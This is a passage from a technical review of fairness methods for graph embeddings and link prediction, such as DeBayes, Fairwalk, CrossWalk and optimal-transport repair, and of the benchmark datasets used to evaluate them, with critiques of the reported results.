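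On DBLP, Bose and Hamilton's adversarial filters hid the continent better than DeBayes did, even from the support vector machine, but they lowered link prediction AUC much more. The comparison therefore doesn't show that DeBayes has the better trade-off there. On MovieLens-100k, Fairwalk made gender easier to predict.

### Clean embeddings and unfair links

Buyl and De Bie argue that a developer who wants fair link predictions must check more than the embedding. People affected by the predictions may not care what the vectors contain, some link predictors have no embedding, and CNE also uses a prior. In their experiments on MovieLens-100k, DeBayes and the adversarial filters both reduced gender leakage to near chance, but neither made predictions nearly as fair as random ones. However, the fairness gaps were already small in the untreated models.

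This seems to conflict with the rule that an independent embedding guarantees parity. For DeBayes, the prediction prior can explain the difference if women and men rate different numbers of films. For the adversarial filters, which predict from the vectors alone, the more likely explanations are sensitive information left in the vectors or chance differences among the 943 users.

Laclau, Redko and colleagues ran their own comparison of CNE and DeBayes in *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2020). They divided the rate of predicted links among mixed pairs by the rate among same-group pairs, so a value of 1 means the two kinds of pair are treated equally. The table shows the change from CNE to DeBayes.

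| Network and attribute | Linear probe (AUC) | Link prediction (AUC) | Mixed rate / same-group rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs, party | 0.97 → 0.64 | 0.93 → 0.88 | 0.03 → 0.53 |
| DBLP, continent | 0.55 → 0.51 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.03 → 0.04 |

On DBLP, the linear probe performed almost at chance in identifying the continent, but the model still predicted links within a continent about 25 times as often as links between continents. Buyl and De Bie's support vector machine could identify the continent, so the embedding probably contained that information. The result therefore supports their argument less strongly than it seems to, and is better evidence that a linear probe can miss the clusters that drive link predictions.

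Mattos and colleagues also argue that fair node embeddings don't lead to fair link prediction, for a reason specific to GNNs. Message passing can give identical vectors to nodes with similarly shaped surroundings, even if the nodes belong to different groups. A predictor then can't distinguish a pair of women from a mixed pair, so it gives both the same score, and training can't make the scores differ. This is a problem only where fairness requires different scores.

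### Penalising the distance to a fair model

In *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection* (2021), published a year after DeBayes, Buyl and De Bie proposed constraining the predictions instead. Their method first defines a set of fair models. For demographic parity, these are all models whose average link probability is the same for every combination of groups. The method then finds the fair model closest to the current one and penalises the distance between them.

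The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the information lost by using the current model in place of the fair one. To find the closest fair model, the method multiplies the odds of all pairs in the same combination of groups by the same factor. In the blog example, the current model gives 0.20 to same-side pairs and 0.05 to mixed pairs. Multiplying their odds by 0.57 and 2.71, respectively, brings both probabilities to the overall average of 0.125. If the pairs within a combination had different probabilities, their order would stay the same.

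Training minimises

−log(probability of the observed graph) + γ × KL(fair model ‖ current model),

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The method finds a new closest fair model after each update. For equal opportunity, it compares averages over existing links only. The penalty works with any model that produces link probabilities, including models without an embedding.

A model can reduce its parity gap without treating groups more equally. If it scores one kind of pair 0.9 and another 0.5, lowering the 0.9 to 0.6 shrinks the gap from 0.4 to 0.1, but pairs of the first kind still rank highest. Buyl and De Bie therefore also report a rank score, the highest AUC with which the predictions separate one combination of groups from the rest, which is ideally 0.5. The table gives averages over ten runs with γ = 100. Leakage is the AUC of a linear probe.

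| Data and method | Link AUC | Leakage | Parity gap | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs, CNE | 0.962 | 0.979 | 0.077 | 0.679 |
| Political blogs, DeBayes | 0.937 | 0.699 | 0.012 | 0.615 |
| Political blogs, CNE with penalty | 0.882 | 0.765 | 0.010 | 0.577 |
| MovieLens-100k (age), CNE | 0.906 | 0.547 | 0.046 | 0.536 |
| MovieLens-100k (age), DeBayes | 0.921 | 0.524 | 0.062 | 0.536 |
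| MovieLens-100k (age), CNE with penalty | 0.915 | 0.588 | 0.013 | 0.511 |

On MovieLens-100k, DeBayes lowered leakage but widened the parity gap, while the penalty did the opposite. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that improving one measure does not always improve the other, although even the untreated embedding leaked little.

On the political blogs, DeBayes removed most of the parity gap and lost 0.025 of AUC, so the paper's statement that DeBayes did not improve fairness scores over CNE is wrong for that dataset. The penalty reached a similar gap but lost 0.080 of AUC. The penalty achieved a better rank score, and a smaller γ might have preserved more accuracy, so one setting is not enough to tell which method has the better trade-off curve. The penalty also raised the training time on the blogs from 105 to 574 seconds, whereas DeBayes took 98.

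An embedding can give fairer predictions while leaking more about the sensitive attribute. In a simpler model that predicts links from dot products, the parity penalty raised age leakage on MovieLens-100k from 0.657 to 0.759, and the equal opportunity penalty raised gender leakage on Facebook from 0.630 to 0.769. The model may be encoding the attribute to correct for it. With the parity penalty, its leakage on Facebook was exactly 0.500 in every run, but that isn't evidence of independence. Buyl and De Bie explain that tuning sometimes selected a probe so heavily restricted that it scored 0.5.

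Mattos and colleagues correct the predictions even later, after training. Their method, MORAL, trains a separate predictor for each combination of groups and merges the rankings so that each combination keeps roughly the share of links it has in the original graph. As *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* points out, this prevents the predictor from amplifying a bias but preserves any bias already in the graph.

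### Reusing the embedding for another task

An embedding that is independent of gender guarantees demographic parity even if the developer passes it to someone else for a task that has not yet been specified. But Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) point out in *Fair Representation* that predictions from it may violate equal opportunity as badly as possible.

For example, suppose an embedding records only whether a student lives north or south of a river, with half the women and half the men on each side. All the women who want to join the chess club live in the north, and all the men who want to join live in the south. Inviting everyone from the north satisfies parity, but it reaches every woman who wants to join and none of the men who do. Shen and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the embedding also determines the label. But when base rates differ, no independent embedding can determine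 the label, so the guarantee is only approximate.

Even parity can fail when the population changes. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove that only an embedding that gives everyone the same vector can guarantee parity for every population. In the river example, if only women from the north and men from the south apply for a job, choosing northerners selects every woman and no man. Lechner and colleagues argue that such shifts are common because each university programme or bank branch has its own applicants. Their proof uses an extreme population, though, and a small shift may do little harm.

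The fair-model penalty guarantees much less for a new task, because it applies only to the link predictions made during training. Even for those predictions, according to *fairret* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023), adding a penalty is equivalent to requiring fairness only as the penalty's weight grows without limit. The paper's software extends the approach to other definitions of fairness, such as equal precision across groups. A developer who trains the new predictor can therefore add a suitable penalty, but one who hands over the embedding cannot control how the recipient uses it.

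DeBayes protects such a developer better if its embedding hides the attribute, but no theorem limits how much of it can still leak. The fair prediction prior doesn't help, because the recipient gets only the vectors. The vectors may also lack information that was in the training prior, including information the new task needs. When Kang and colleagues used ordinary CNE vectors to predict bloggers' interests, they got a macro-F1 of 0.183, compared with 0.254 for DeepWalk. They attribute this to the prior, which contained each blogger's number of links and so kept that information out of the embedding.

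## Changing the random walks or the graph before embedding

DeBayes requires an embedding program that combines its vectors with a prior, which most programs don't do. Several other methods instead alter the random walks, the links, or the weight of each link in the training loss.

### Random walks in node2vec

node2vec trains its vectors in much the same way as DeepWalk, but each step of its walks depends on the step before. Forth, in *Systematic Evaluation of Graph Sampling Methods*, sets out the rule. Suppose a walk has just moved from node t to node v. The chance that it goes next to a neighbour x is proportional to the weight of the link from v to x, multiplied by

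- 1/p if x is t itself,
- 1 if x is linked to t,
- 1/q otherwise.

A high p discourages the walk from turning back, and a low q sends it further away.

In the school network, suppose a walk has gone from Ana to Carla. It can return to Ana, continue to Bea or Dina, who are also Ana's friends, or go to Finn, who isn't. With p = q = 1, each of the four has a probability of 0.25, as in DeepWalk. Lowering q to 0.5 raises Finn's probability to 0.4, and raising q to 2 lowers it to 0.14. The rule doesn't use gender, but it can still change how often walks cross between the groups.

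### Fairwalk

At each step, Fairwalk chooses among the groups represented in a node's neighbours with equal probability, then picks a random neighbour from the chosen group. If the neighbours belong to K groups and n of them are in the same group as a neighbour x, including x, the walk moves to x with probability 1/(K × n). For example, Carla has three female friends and one male friend, Finn, so the walk moves from her to Finn with probability 1/2 and to each of the women with probability 1/6.

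Ana's friends are all women, so K is 1, n is 3 and each friend has a probability of 1/3, as in an ordinary walk. Bea, Georg and Hugo also have friends of only one gender, so Fairwalk has an effect only once a walk reaches one of the four students with friends of both genders. Buyl and De Bie suggest that this is why it made no significant difference on DBLP, where many authors have written papers only with people on their own continent. Laclau and colleagues also found no difference there, as a linear probe for continent had an AUC of 0.77 with or without Fairwalk. On the political blogs, the AUC for party fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

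On MovieLens-100k, Fairwalk made gender easier to recover from the embeddings and made link prediction slightly worse. Buyl and De Bie call the first result surprising but don't explain it. One possible reason is that users in this network link only to films, so Fairwalk changes only the steps from a film to a user. If 30 women and 70 men rated a film, the walk goes to each woman with probability 1/60 and to each man with probability 1/140. Women then appear in the walks more often than men who rated the same films, and the embeddings may reflect this difference.

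### CrossWalk

Khajehnejad, Khajehnejad and colleagues (2021), in *CrossWalk*, also steer walks that are still deep inside a group. They first run short random walks from each node v and calculate m(v), the share of visited nodes that belong to other groups. Nodes near a boundary have a high m. If all links start with equal weight, the new probability of moving from v to a neighbour x is

- (1 − α) × m(x)^β / Σ m(z)^β if x is in v's group,
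- (α/K) × m(x)^β / Σ m(z)^β if x is in another group.

Each sum covers v's neighbours in the same group as x, and K is now the number of other groups among v's neighbours. The setting α determines how often a walk leaves the group when it can, and β determines how strongly it favours nodes near a boundary.

With walks of two steps, m is 1/18 for Ana and Bea and 1/6 for Carla and Dina. At β = 1, a walk at Ana is therefore three times as likely to go to Carla as to Bea, and its chance of reaching Carla or Dina rises from 2/3 to 6/7. A walk at Carla has these probabilities:

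| Next node | Ordinary walk | Fairwalk | CrossWalk, α = 0.5 | CrossWalk, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Bea | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Dina | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Finn | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

In the last column, CrossWalk separates the groups more than an ordinary walk does. Khajehnejad and colleagues explain in an appendix that this happens whenever α is smaller than the share of a node's neighbours who belong to other groups. Setting α below that share therefore reverses the method's intended effect rather than weakening it.

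CrossWalk also needs a group boundary that short walks can reach. If the short walks from all of a node's neighbours stay inside the group, every m in the formula is zero and the new probabilities are 0/0. A program then needs another rule for setting them, and that rule can't use m to steer walks towards the boundary.

Khajehnejad and colleagues evaluated their method, CrossWalk, by disparity, the variance between groups in an algorithm's performance. On friendships among students at Rice University and on a Twitter network, CrossWalk reduced disparity more than Fairwalk did, with a small loss of overall performance. They did not test whether a probe could recover the sensitive attribute from the embeddings, which is possible even when disparity is low.

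### An audit of CrossWalk

Vetter, Forth and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Through Controlled (Un)Awareness in Node Embeddings*, ran the missing test on nine networks of 2,504 to 49,222 people, all taken from Pokec, a Slovak social network. Three contained small towns far apart, three contained clusters of neighbouring towns, and three contained adjacent districts of one city. For each network, they tried every combination of five values each for p, q and α and seven for β, 875 settings in all. As the probe, they used label propagation, which gives each unlabelled person the label of similar labelled people, and they supplied half of the labels.

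When location was the sensitive attribute, it was harder to recover from CrossWalk embeddings than from node2vec embeddings at α = 0.99 and β = 15, and easier at α = 0.01 and β = 1. Changing p and q had little effect. No setting mixed the embeddings of towns that were far apart. Vetter and colleagues suggest that there may be too few links between such towns for the walks to cross from one to another. CrossWalk can make walks use existing links more often but can't add new links.

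Both of these settings also made age harder to predict, although the method was not trying to hide it, and no setting predicted age better than node2vec did. The embeddings therefore lost useful information whether the method hid location or exposed it.

Forth ran a related experiment on three Pokec networks, with age in three brackets as the sensitive attribute and location as the useful one. The table shows the lowest and highest shares of correct predictions across all settings.

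| Network | Age: majority guess | Age: node2vec | Age: CrossWalk | Location: node2vec | Location: CrossWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate towns | 46% | 73–75% | 54–89% | 98% | 97–99% |
| Four towns in two regions | 57% | 75–77% | 59–88% | 76–77% | 69–76% |
| Five city districts | 72% | 79–81% | 73–88% | 45–47% | 37–45% |

In the city districts, the probe could still find many of the people under 20, even at the setting that hid age best. Its overall accuracy there was only one point above that of always guessing the largest age bracket. But its F1 score for under-20s, who made up 13% of the network, never fell below 0.38 at any setting, while always guessing the largest bracket would give them an F1 of zero.

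The scores near 90% arise because CrossWalk uses everyone's age to set the walks, including the ages that the probe later has to predict, which differs from ordinary leakage. With a small α, walks stay among people of one age bracket, so the vectors record the bracket even where the friendships alone would not reveal it. Vetter and colleagues warn that someone could misuse the method to identify members of minorities, although that person would already need a record of who belongs to those minorities.

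They also describe the settings that expose location as better for "distributive justice", because the probe then recovers location about equally well for every group. This is a strange standard for an attribute that is supposed to be hidden. Suppose three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a network. If the embeddings contain no information about group membership, a probe that always predicts the largest group has F1 scores of 0.67, 0 and 0. A probe that classifies everyone correctly scores 1 for all three groups, so complete exposure has the lowest possible disparity.

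### Adding links by optimal transport

Laclau and colleagues change the graph itself, so their method can connect groups that have few links between them. Each row of the link matrix lists one person's links. The method matches the rows of one group to those of the other at the lowest total cost, a problem known as optimal transport:

minimise Σ γᵢⱼMᵢⱼ.

Here Mᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the rows of person i in group 0 and person j in group 1, and γᵢⱼ is how much of i the method matches to j. Everyone in a group has the same total to match. The method then moves each row towards its match:

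Ã₀ = π₀A₀ + π₁N₀γA₁,

where A₀ and A₁ hold the two groups' rows, π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the network and N₀ is the size of group 0. The rows of group 1 change in the same way. (The printed formula leaves out N₀, although the paper's definition of the matching step includes it.)

In the school network, one of the optimal matchings pairs Carla with Emil, Dina with Finn, Ana with Georg and Bea with Hugo. Carla's friends are Ana, Bea, Dina and Finn, and Emil's are Dina, Finn, Georg and Hugo. After the repair, Carla and Emil have the same row, with a weight of 1 for Dina and Finn and 0.5 for Ana, Bea, Georg and Hugo. Nothing in the row indicates which of the two is the woman. But Carla's friend Ana now has the same weight as Georg, whom Carla doesn't know, so a link predictor can no longer distinguish Ana from Georg.

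The repaired rows match this closely because the two halves of the school are mirror images. In real networks, the groups differ in size and structure, so the rows match only roughly. The table shows results before and after the repair, using the same measures as the earlier comparison of CNE and DeBayes.

| Network and program | Linear probe (AUC) | Link prediction (AUC) | Mixed rate / same-group rate |
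|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs, node2vec | 0.97 → 0.78 | 0.75 → 0.66 | 0.10 → 0.54 |
| Political blogs, CNE | 0.97 → 0.73 | 0.93 → 0.86 | 0.03 → 0.83 |
| Facebook, node2vec | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| DBLP, node2vec | 0.77 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 0.78 | 0.14 → 1.26 |

On the blogs, adding random links between the parties lowered leakage further, to 0.63, but also reduced the link prediction score to 0.53, close to guessing. DeBayes had lower leakage and more accurate link predictions than the repair with CNE, though its predictions favoured same-party links more.

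Accuracy fell most on DBLP, where the predictions went from strongly favouring links within a continent to favouring links between continents. Laclau and colleagues attribute the loss to the groups' unequal sizes. Another likely reason is that, for more than two groups, the method replaces every row with a combination of rows from one common set, which keeps little of an author's own few links.

An optional penalty keeps people with similar links similar to each other after the repair. On the blogs, it preserved most of node2vec's accuracy, with an AUC of 0.73, but also most of the leakage, at 0.94.

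The theory behind the repair assumes that the two groups are equally common and that predicted links are at least as likely within each group as between them. Under these assumptions, the ratio in the last column can't exceed the ratio of the two groups' overall link rates. Laclau and colleagues conclude that a developer can work with the groups of single nodes instead of pairs. But the theorem gives only an upper bound. In the school network, women and men have equally many friends, so the bound is 1, while the actual ratio is 2/16 divided by 12/12, or 0.125. Equal link rates therefore guarantee very little, and the argument for the method depends on how well it matches whole rows. The matching also aims to remove every difference between the groups' links, whether it comes from discrimination or taste.

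### Reweighting links to imitate an unbiased graph

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations*, start from an explicit account of how links arise. They assume that each pair of nodes first has a link probability that doesn't depend on any attribute. The attributes of the two nodes then multiply this probability by a factor R. Their method estimates R for each combination of attributes as

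R = (share of links with this combination) / (share of all pairs with this combination).

It calculates a second factor, R̃, in the same way from the non-sensitive attributes alone, and trains the embedding on the loss

Σ L_edge(u, v) × R̃/R, summed over the links.

If the weights R̃/R are correct, the expected weighted loss equals the expected loss on a graph that formed without the sensitive attribute, because a link that the attribute made R/R̃ times as likely counts R̃/R times as much.

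In the school network, gender is the only attribute, so R̃ is 1. Same-gender pairs make up 12 of the 14 friendships and 12 of the 28 possible pairs, so their R is (12/14)/(12/28), or 2. For mixed pairs, R is (2/14)/(16/28), or 0.25. Each same-gender friendship therefore gets a weight of 0.5 and each mixed one a weight of 4, which makes the weighted link rate 0.5 for both kinds of pair.

Yet all three of Ana's friends are still women, so halving the weight of those friendships doesn't place her any closer to the men. The theorem is about an average over all the graphs that could have formed, and in the one that did form, only four students have mixed friendships. The formula also leaves out the unlinked pairs that training uses as negative examples. All 14 unlinked pairs in the school are mixed, so these examples still push women and men apart. This second problem is small in a large, sparse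 network, because nearly all pairs, mixed or same-gender, are unlinked.

The account of how links arise is also open to doubt. It assumes the sensitive attribute only redirects links and doesn't change how many there are among people with the same non-sensitive attributes. Wang and colleagues state that embeddings learned from the imagined graph are guaranteed to be unbiased, but this doesn't follow if a non-sensitive attribute is related to the sensitive one. If students make friends through sport and most footballers are boys, the imagined graph still contains the groups of footballers, so an embedding of it reveals gender.

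Wang and colleagues also propose a penalty that can replace or accompany the weights. For each combination of attributes, it compares the average link score with the average over all pairs that have the same non-sensitive attributes. This resembles a penalty on the demographic parity gap and guarantees nothing about the embedding.

They tested the methods on a sample of Pokec with 67,796 users. The table gives results for hiding which of two regions a user lives in. The first number in each cell is the share of users whose region a linear probe identified. For random vectors, this share was 0.497. The second number is NDCG@10, which is higher when a user's true friends rank near the top of a list of 100 candidates. GCN, GAT and SGC are types of GNN.

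| Program | Untreated | Fairwalk | Weights | Penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| node2vec | 0.842 / 0.549 | 0.846 / 0.512 | 0.801 / 0.482 | 0.649 / 0.535 | 0.637 / 0.451 |
| GCN | 0.745 / 0.387 | 0.762 / 0.281 | 0.580 / 0.380 | 0.611 / 0.336 | 0.495 / 0.339 |
| GAT | 0.820 / 0.362 | 0.808 / 0.329 | 0.678 / 0.345 | 0.766 / 0.355 | 0.636 / 0.310 |
| SGC | 0.781 / 0.498 | 0.782 / 0.446 | 0.740 / 0.483 | 0.768 / 0.480 | 0.732 / 0.464 |

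Only one of the sixteen treated embeddings, GCN with both weights and penalty, brought the probe down to chance, and its NDCG@10 fell by 12%. For GCN, the weights alone removed two thirds of the leakage above chance and barely lowered NDCG@10. For node2vec, the weights removed little leakage and lowered NDCG@10 by 12%, while the penalty, which has less theory behind it, worked much better. However, this version of node2vec used single-step walks, so the result may not apply to the usual version. Fairwalk reduced utility in every case without clearly reducing leakage.

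Wang and colleagues also report that their method outperforms Bose and Hamilton's adversarial filters, but the comparison is uneven because the filters had to hide gender, region and age together, while the new method hid one at a time. With node2vec, the probe's score for region was 0.8423 both with and without the filters, so the adversarial training probably had no effect there.

The scores for age are hard to interpret. The probe identified the age of only 0.07% of users from random vectors, whereas always guessing the most common age would be right for at least 0.8%, because there are at most about 120 possible ages. A score near that of random vectors is therefore no evidence that an embedding hides age.

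### What an edited graph can guarantee

Editing the input could in principle give a stronger guarantee than any method described so far. If the edited graph G′ is independent of everyone's sensitive attribute S, then so is any embedding Z computed from G′ alone. A calculation can't add information that its input lacks, so I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; G′). The developer could therefore use any embedding program without testing its output for independence.

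None of these methods is known to produce such a graph. Each balances some summary of the links, but other features of the graph can still reveal the attribute. On the political blogs, optimal transport lowered the assortativity coefficient from 0.81 to 0.14, where 1 means that all links stay within groups and 0 means that links form regardless of group. The linear probe still had an AUC of 0.78. Even a coefficient of zero would not be enough to hide the attribute. If women have ten friends each, men have two, and everyone chooses friends without regard to gender, the number of friends still reveals who is a woman.

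The edits can also reveal the sensitive attribute, because the developer calculates them from it. In the repaired school network, exactly one woman and one man share each row. An attacker who knows how the repair works and that Carla is a woman can find that Emil has the same row and conclude that he is a man. A probe that predicts the same gender for similar people would misclassify Emil, making the repair look effective.

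## What the standard test datasets can show

Most studies of fair GNNs choose from the same few datasets: German, Credit, Bail (also called Recidivism) and Pokec. The first three began as tables of personal records without links. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (2021) turned them into graphs by linking people with similar records. Only Pokec, a social network, has links that people made themselves.

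The first three base-rate gaps below follow from counts in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024). The Pokec counts come from *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) and cover smaller samples of 7,659 and 6,185 users.

| Dataset | People | Links join people with | Label to predict | Sensitive attribute | Base-rate gap |
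|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 bank clients | similar credit accounts | good or bad credit risk | gender | 7.5 points |
| Bail | 18,876 defendants | similar criminal records and demographics | bail or no bail | race | 7.5 points |
| Credit | 30,000 card holders | similar spending and payments | default or no default | age | 5.6 points |
| Pokec-z, Pokec-n | 67,796 and 66,569 users | a connection on the site | field of work | region | about 3 points |

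These base-rate gaps are small. Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that, under exact parity, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 7.5% on German and Bail. Ordinary predictors already make far more errors than that, so the bound explains little of any accuracy that a fair method loses on these datasets.

### What similarity links add

Suppose a bank links a client who borrowed €5,000 to two others who borrowed €4,900 and €5,100. The three amounts average €5,000, so message passing adds nothing to the client's own record. In a social network, by contrast, a friend's record may contain information that the user's own record lacks. Similarity links are calculated from the records, so a model that has the records could in principle do just as well without the graph. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023) gives this as the reason a model without links did well on Bail and Credit. *Grad2Fair*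 (2026) likewise notes that Bail lacks the structural complexity of Pokec.

Similarity links can still carry information about the sensitive attribute. The next table gives the share of links that join people of the same group and the share that join people with the same label, with the corresponding shares among random pairs in brackets. The first three rows are calculated from Qian and colleagues' counts of each type of link. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reports the shares for the small Pokec samples.

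| Graph | Same group | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| German | 80% (57%) | 59% (58%) |
| Bail | 52% (50%) | 78% (53%) |
| Credit | 96% (84%) | 74% (66%) |
| Pokec-z | 96% (54%) | 59% (50%) |
| Pokec-n | 95% (55%) | 59% (51%) |

On German, the links help predict gender but are almost useless for predicting credit risk, so message passing adds gender information to the embedding without improving the prediction. Sasaki reports the two Pokec shares in reverse, with about 95% of links joining users with the same label. This is probably a mix-up, because copying a neighbour's label would then usually give the right answer, yet the GNNs in that study's main comparison had less than 70% accuracy on these samples.

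### A model that ignores the links

Qian and colleagues compared a GCN with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that uses only each person's own features, to test whether the links help. They also tested two fair GNNs: FairGNN, which uses adversarial training, and NIFTY, which trains the embedding to change little when a person's sensitive attribute is flipped. Each table cell gives accuracy in per cent, then the parity gap in percentage points, with the spread over five runs.

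| Dataset | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4 ± 1.4 / 7.3 ± 6.4 | 71.5 ± 1.2 / 36.7 ± 11.6 | 69.8 ± 0.6 / 1.8 ± 3.2 | 70.4 ± 1.4 / 4.8 ± 1.7 |
| Bail | 88.1 ± 0.6 / 0.8 ± 0.5 | 84.5 ± 1.3 / 7.4 ± 0.9 | 84.5 ± 1.1 / 7.3 ± 0.9 | 77.7 ± 7.1 / 5.0 ± 0.3 |
| Credit | 76.9 ± 1.9 / 2.3 ± 4.5 | 73.6 ± 0.8 / 11.5 ± 1.6 | 73.4 ± 1.2 / 4.4 ± 2.7 | 73.5 ± 1.8 / 8.6 ± 0.5 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2 ± 1.1 / 2.8 ± 0.7 | 69.4 ± 0.2 / 4.8 ± 1.0 | 66.0 ± 2.1 / 2.4 ± 1.5 | 64.5 ± 1.1 / 3.5 ± 1.9 |
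| Pokec-n | 67.4 ± 0.4 / 6.6 ± 1.1 | 70.2 ± 0.5 / 7.8 ± 0.8 | 65.7 ± 2.5 / 5.8 ± 3.1 | 65.6 ± 1.3 / 5.7 ± 0.9 |

The clearest case is Bail, where the MLP was more accurate than every GNN and had a much smaller parity gap. On German, the GCN was no more accurate than the MLP, and its parity gap was five times as large. Removing most of that gap from the GCN mainly undoes the harm from adding the links.

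Qian and colleagues conclude that the links in all the datasets they examined lack meaningful information. That is too strong for Pokec, where the GCN was about three to four points more accurate than the MLP. However, both fair GNNs lost nearly all of this gain, and their parity gaps were not clearly smaller than the MLP's.

The result on Credit is misleading. All four models were less accurate than predicting the more common label for everyone, which is correct for 77.9% of people. The MLP's averages and spreads match, to within rounding, those of four runs that predicted that label for everyone and one run that was no better than the GCN, with an accuracy of 73.0% and a parity gap of 11.3 points.

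The rule for choosing when to stop training can select a model that predicts the same label for everyone. Qian and colleagues keep the training rounds in which accuracy, AUC and F1 on a separate validation set are at least 90% of their best values, then choose the round with the smallest fairness gaps. Predicting the same label for everyone gives a parity gap of zero and passes the accuracy and F1 conditions on the Credit dataset. It can also pass the AUC condition, because AUC depends on how the model ranks people, and the ranking can be good even if every score falls on the same side of the threshold.

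### The replacement datasets

Qian and colleagues built seven new datasets in which links should improve accuracy but also increase bias. For two artificial graphs of 5,000 nodes each, they drew every node's group and label, then drew features that depend on both. They linked each pair of nodes with a probability that depended on both nodes' groups and labels.

Three more datasets are edited versions of German, Bail and Credit. The edited German has 4,000 links removed between people of the same gender with different credit risks, and 2,500 added between people of the same gender with the same risk. The GCN's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.1%, but only because the editing used the labels that the model has to predict, which a bank would need to know already to build this graph.

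The last two datasets come from Twitter, and their links show who follows whom. Sport contains 3,508 basketball and baseball players, with the player's sport as the label and race as the sensitive attribute. Occupation contains 6,951 people in psychology or computer science, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The table uses the same measures as before.

| Dataset | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
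|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second artificial graph | 71.0 ± 0.8 / 10.5 ± 1.0 | 79.0 ± 0.6 / 22.0 ± 1.4 | 74.7 ± 1.0 / 1.2 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 0.7 / 31.9 ± 3.8 |
| New German | 71.4 ± 1.4 / 7.3 ± 6.4 | 82.1 ± 1.6 / 24.5 ± 3.5 | 77.5 ± 4.0 / 18.9 ± 7.7 | 74.4 ± 4.4 / 4.3 ± 3.0 |
| Sport | 66.9 ± 1.6 / 30.4 ± 3.4 | 95.2 ± 0.7 / 81.1 ± 1.1 | 94.5 ± 0.7 / 78.5 ± 1.8 | 89.0 ± 4.7 / 70.2 ± 7.1 |
| Occupation | 78.6 ± 0.6 / 21.4 ± 1.6 | 81.7 ± 0.6 / 25.2 ± 1.0 | 80.9 ± 0.4 / 22.8 ± 0.7 | 78.1 ± 1.1 / 20.9 ± 2.4 |

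FairGNN was more accurate than NIFTY on all seven datasets. NIFTY had the smaller average parity gap on four of them, but on both artificial graphs its gap was larger than the untreated GCN's.

Unlike the older datasets, Sport and Occupation have large base-rate gaps of 85.5 and 33.5 percentage points. On Sport, exact parity would force the groups' error rates to sum to at least 85.5%. Occupation is the more useful test because its links are real and exact parity would require a large but not absurd loss of accuracy. On Occupation, FairGNN reduced the GCN's gap by only 2.5 points, and NIFTY did about as well as the MLP.

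### Ten methods on seven datasets

*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten methods on German, Credit, Bail, both Pokec networks and two new co-authorship networks. Seven of the methods aim at fairness between groups, and the other three aim to treat similar individuals alike. For each method, Dong and colleagues searched a grid of settings, kept the one with the lowest validation loss and ran it three times.

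The table gives AUC, followed by the parity gap in points. EDITS cleans the data before training, FairEdit changes the links, and FairVGNN masks features related to the sensitive attribute.

| Method | Pokec-z | German | Credit | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, untreated | 0.665 / 5.5 | 0.569 / 10.4 | 0.536 / 6.7 | 0.872 / 6.5 |
| Fairwalk | 0.649 / 0.6 | 0.541 / 3.4 | 0.555 / 6.2 | 0.721 / 4.7 |
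| CrossWalk | 0.590 / 1.8 | 0.514 / 0.4 | 0.545 / 6.4 | 0.829 / 5.1 |
| GCN, untreated | 0.642 / 10.4 | 0.674 / 32.4 | 0.626 / 20.6 | 0.846 / 8.5 |
| FairGNN | 0.695 / 2.1 | 0.529 / 14.2 | 0.567 / 2.5 | 0.929 / 7.5 |
| NIFTY | 0.626 / 2.5 | 0.629 / 0.3 | 0.619 / 12.5 | 0.856 / 7.9 |
| EDITS | out of memory | 0.600 / 0.2 | 0.611 / 10.7 | 0.923 / 7.4 |
| FairEdit | out of memory | 0.563 / 3.2 | 0.625 / 2.0 | 0.820 / 7.4 |
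| FairVGNN | 0.712 / 6.3 | 0.655 / 3.1 | 0.688 / 9.9 | 0.847 / 6.5 |

Across the seven datasets, four different models had the highest AUC on at least one dataset and four had the smallest parity gap on at least one, but no model had both on the same dataset. Fairwalk had the smallest gap on four datasets, and Dong and colleagues recommend Fairwalk and CrossWalk when fairness matters more than accuracy. But some of the small gaps come from models that predict barely better than chance, such as CrossWalk on German, which had an AUC of 0.514.

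The spreads in this benchmark are also doubtful. For EDITS on German, the parity gap is 0.18 ± 1.78 points over three runs. Three non-negative numbers that average 0.18 can't have a standard deviation above 0.31, so at least one of these figures is wrong or measures something else. The benchmark also has no MLP, so it can't be used to check whether a fair GNN does better than a model that ignores the links.

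### Larger and newer comparisons

Sasaki tested seven fairness methods and an untreated model on nine graphs, using four GNN designs and three stopping rules. Three of the graphs are new and come from databases of facts about notable people. The largest, from Wikidata, has 1.1 million people. Its sensitive attribute is gender, and its label is whether someone is a politician.

The choice of stopping rule affected the parity gap almost as much as the choice of fairness method. On the new graphs, the stopping rule accounted for 47% of the explained variation in the gap, the method for 49% and the GNN design for 4%. On Bail and Credit, the stopping rule accounted for 38%, the method for 55% and the GNN design for 7%. Several methods meant to improve fairness instead raised accuracy and widened the parity gap.

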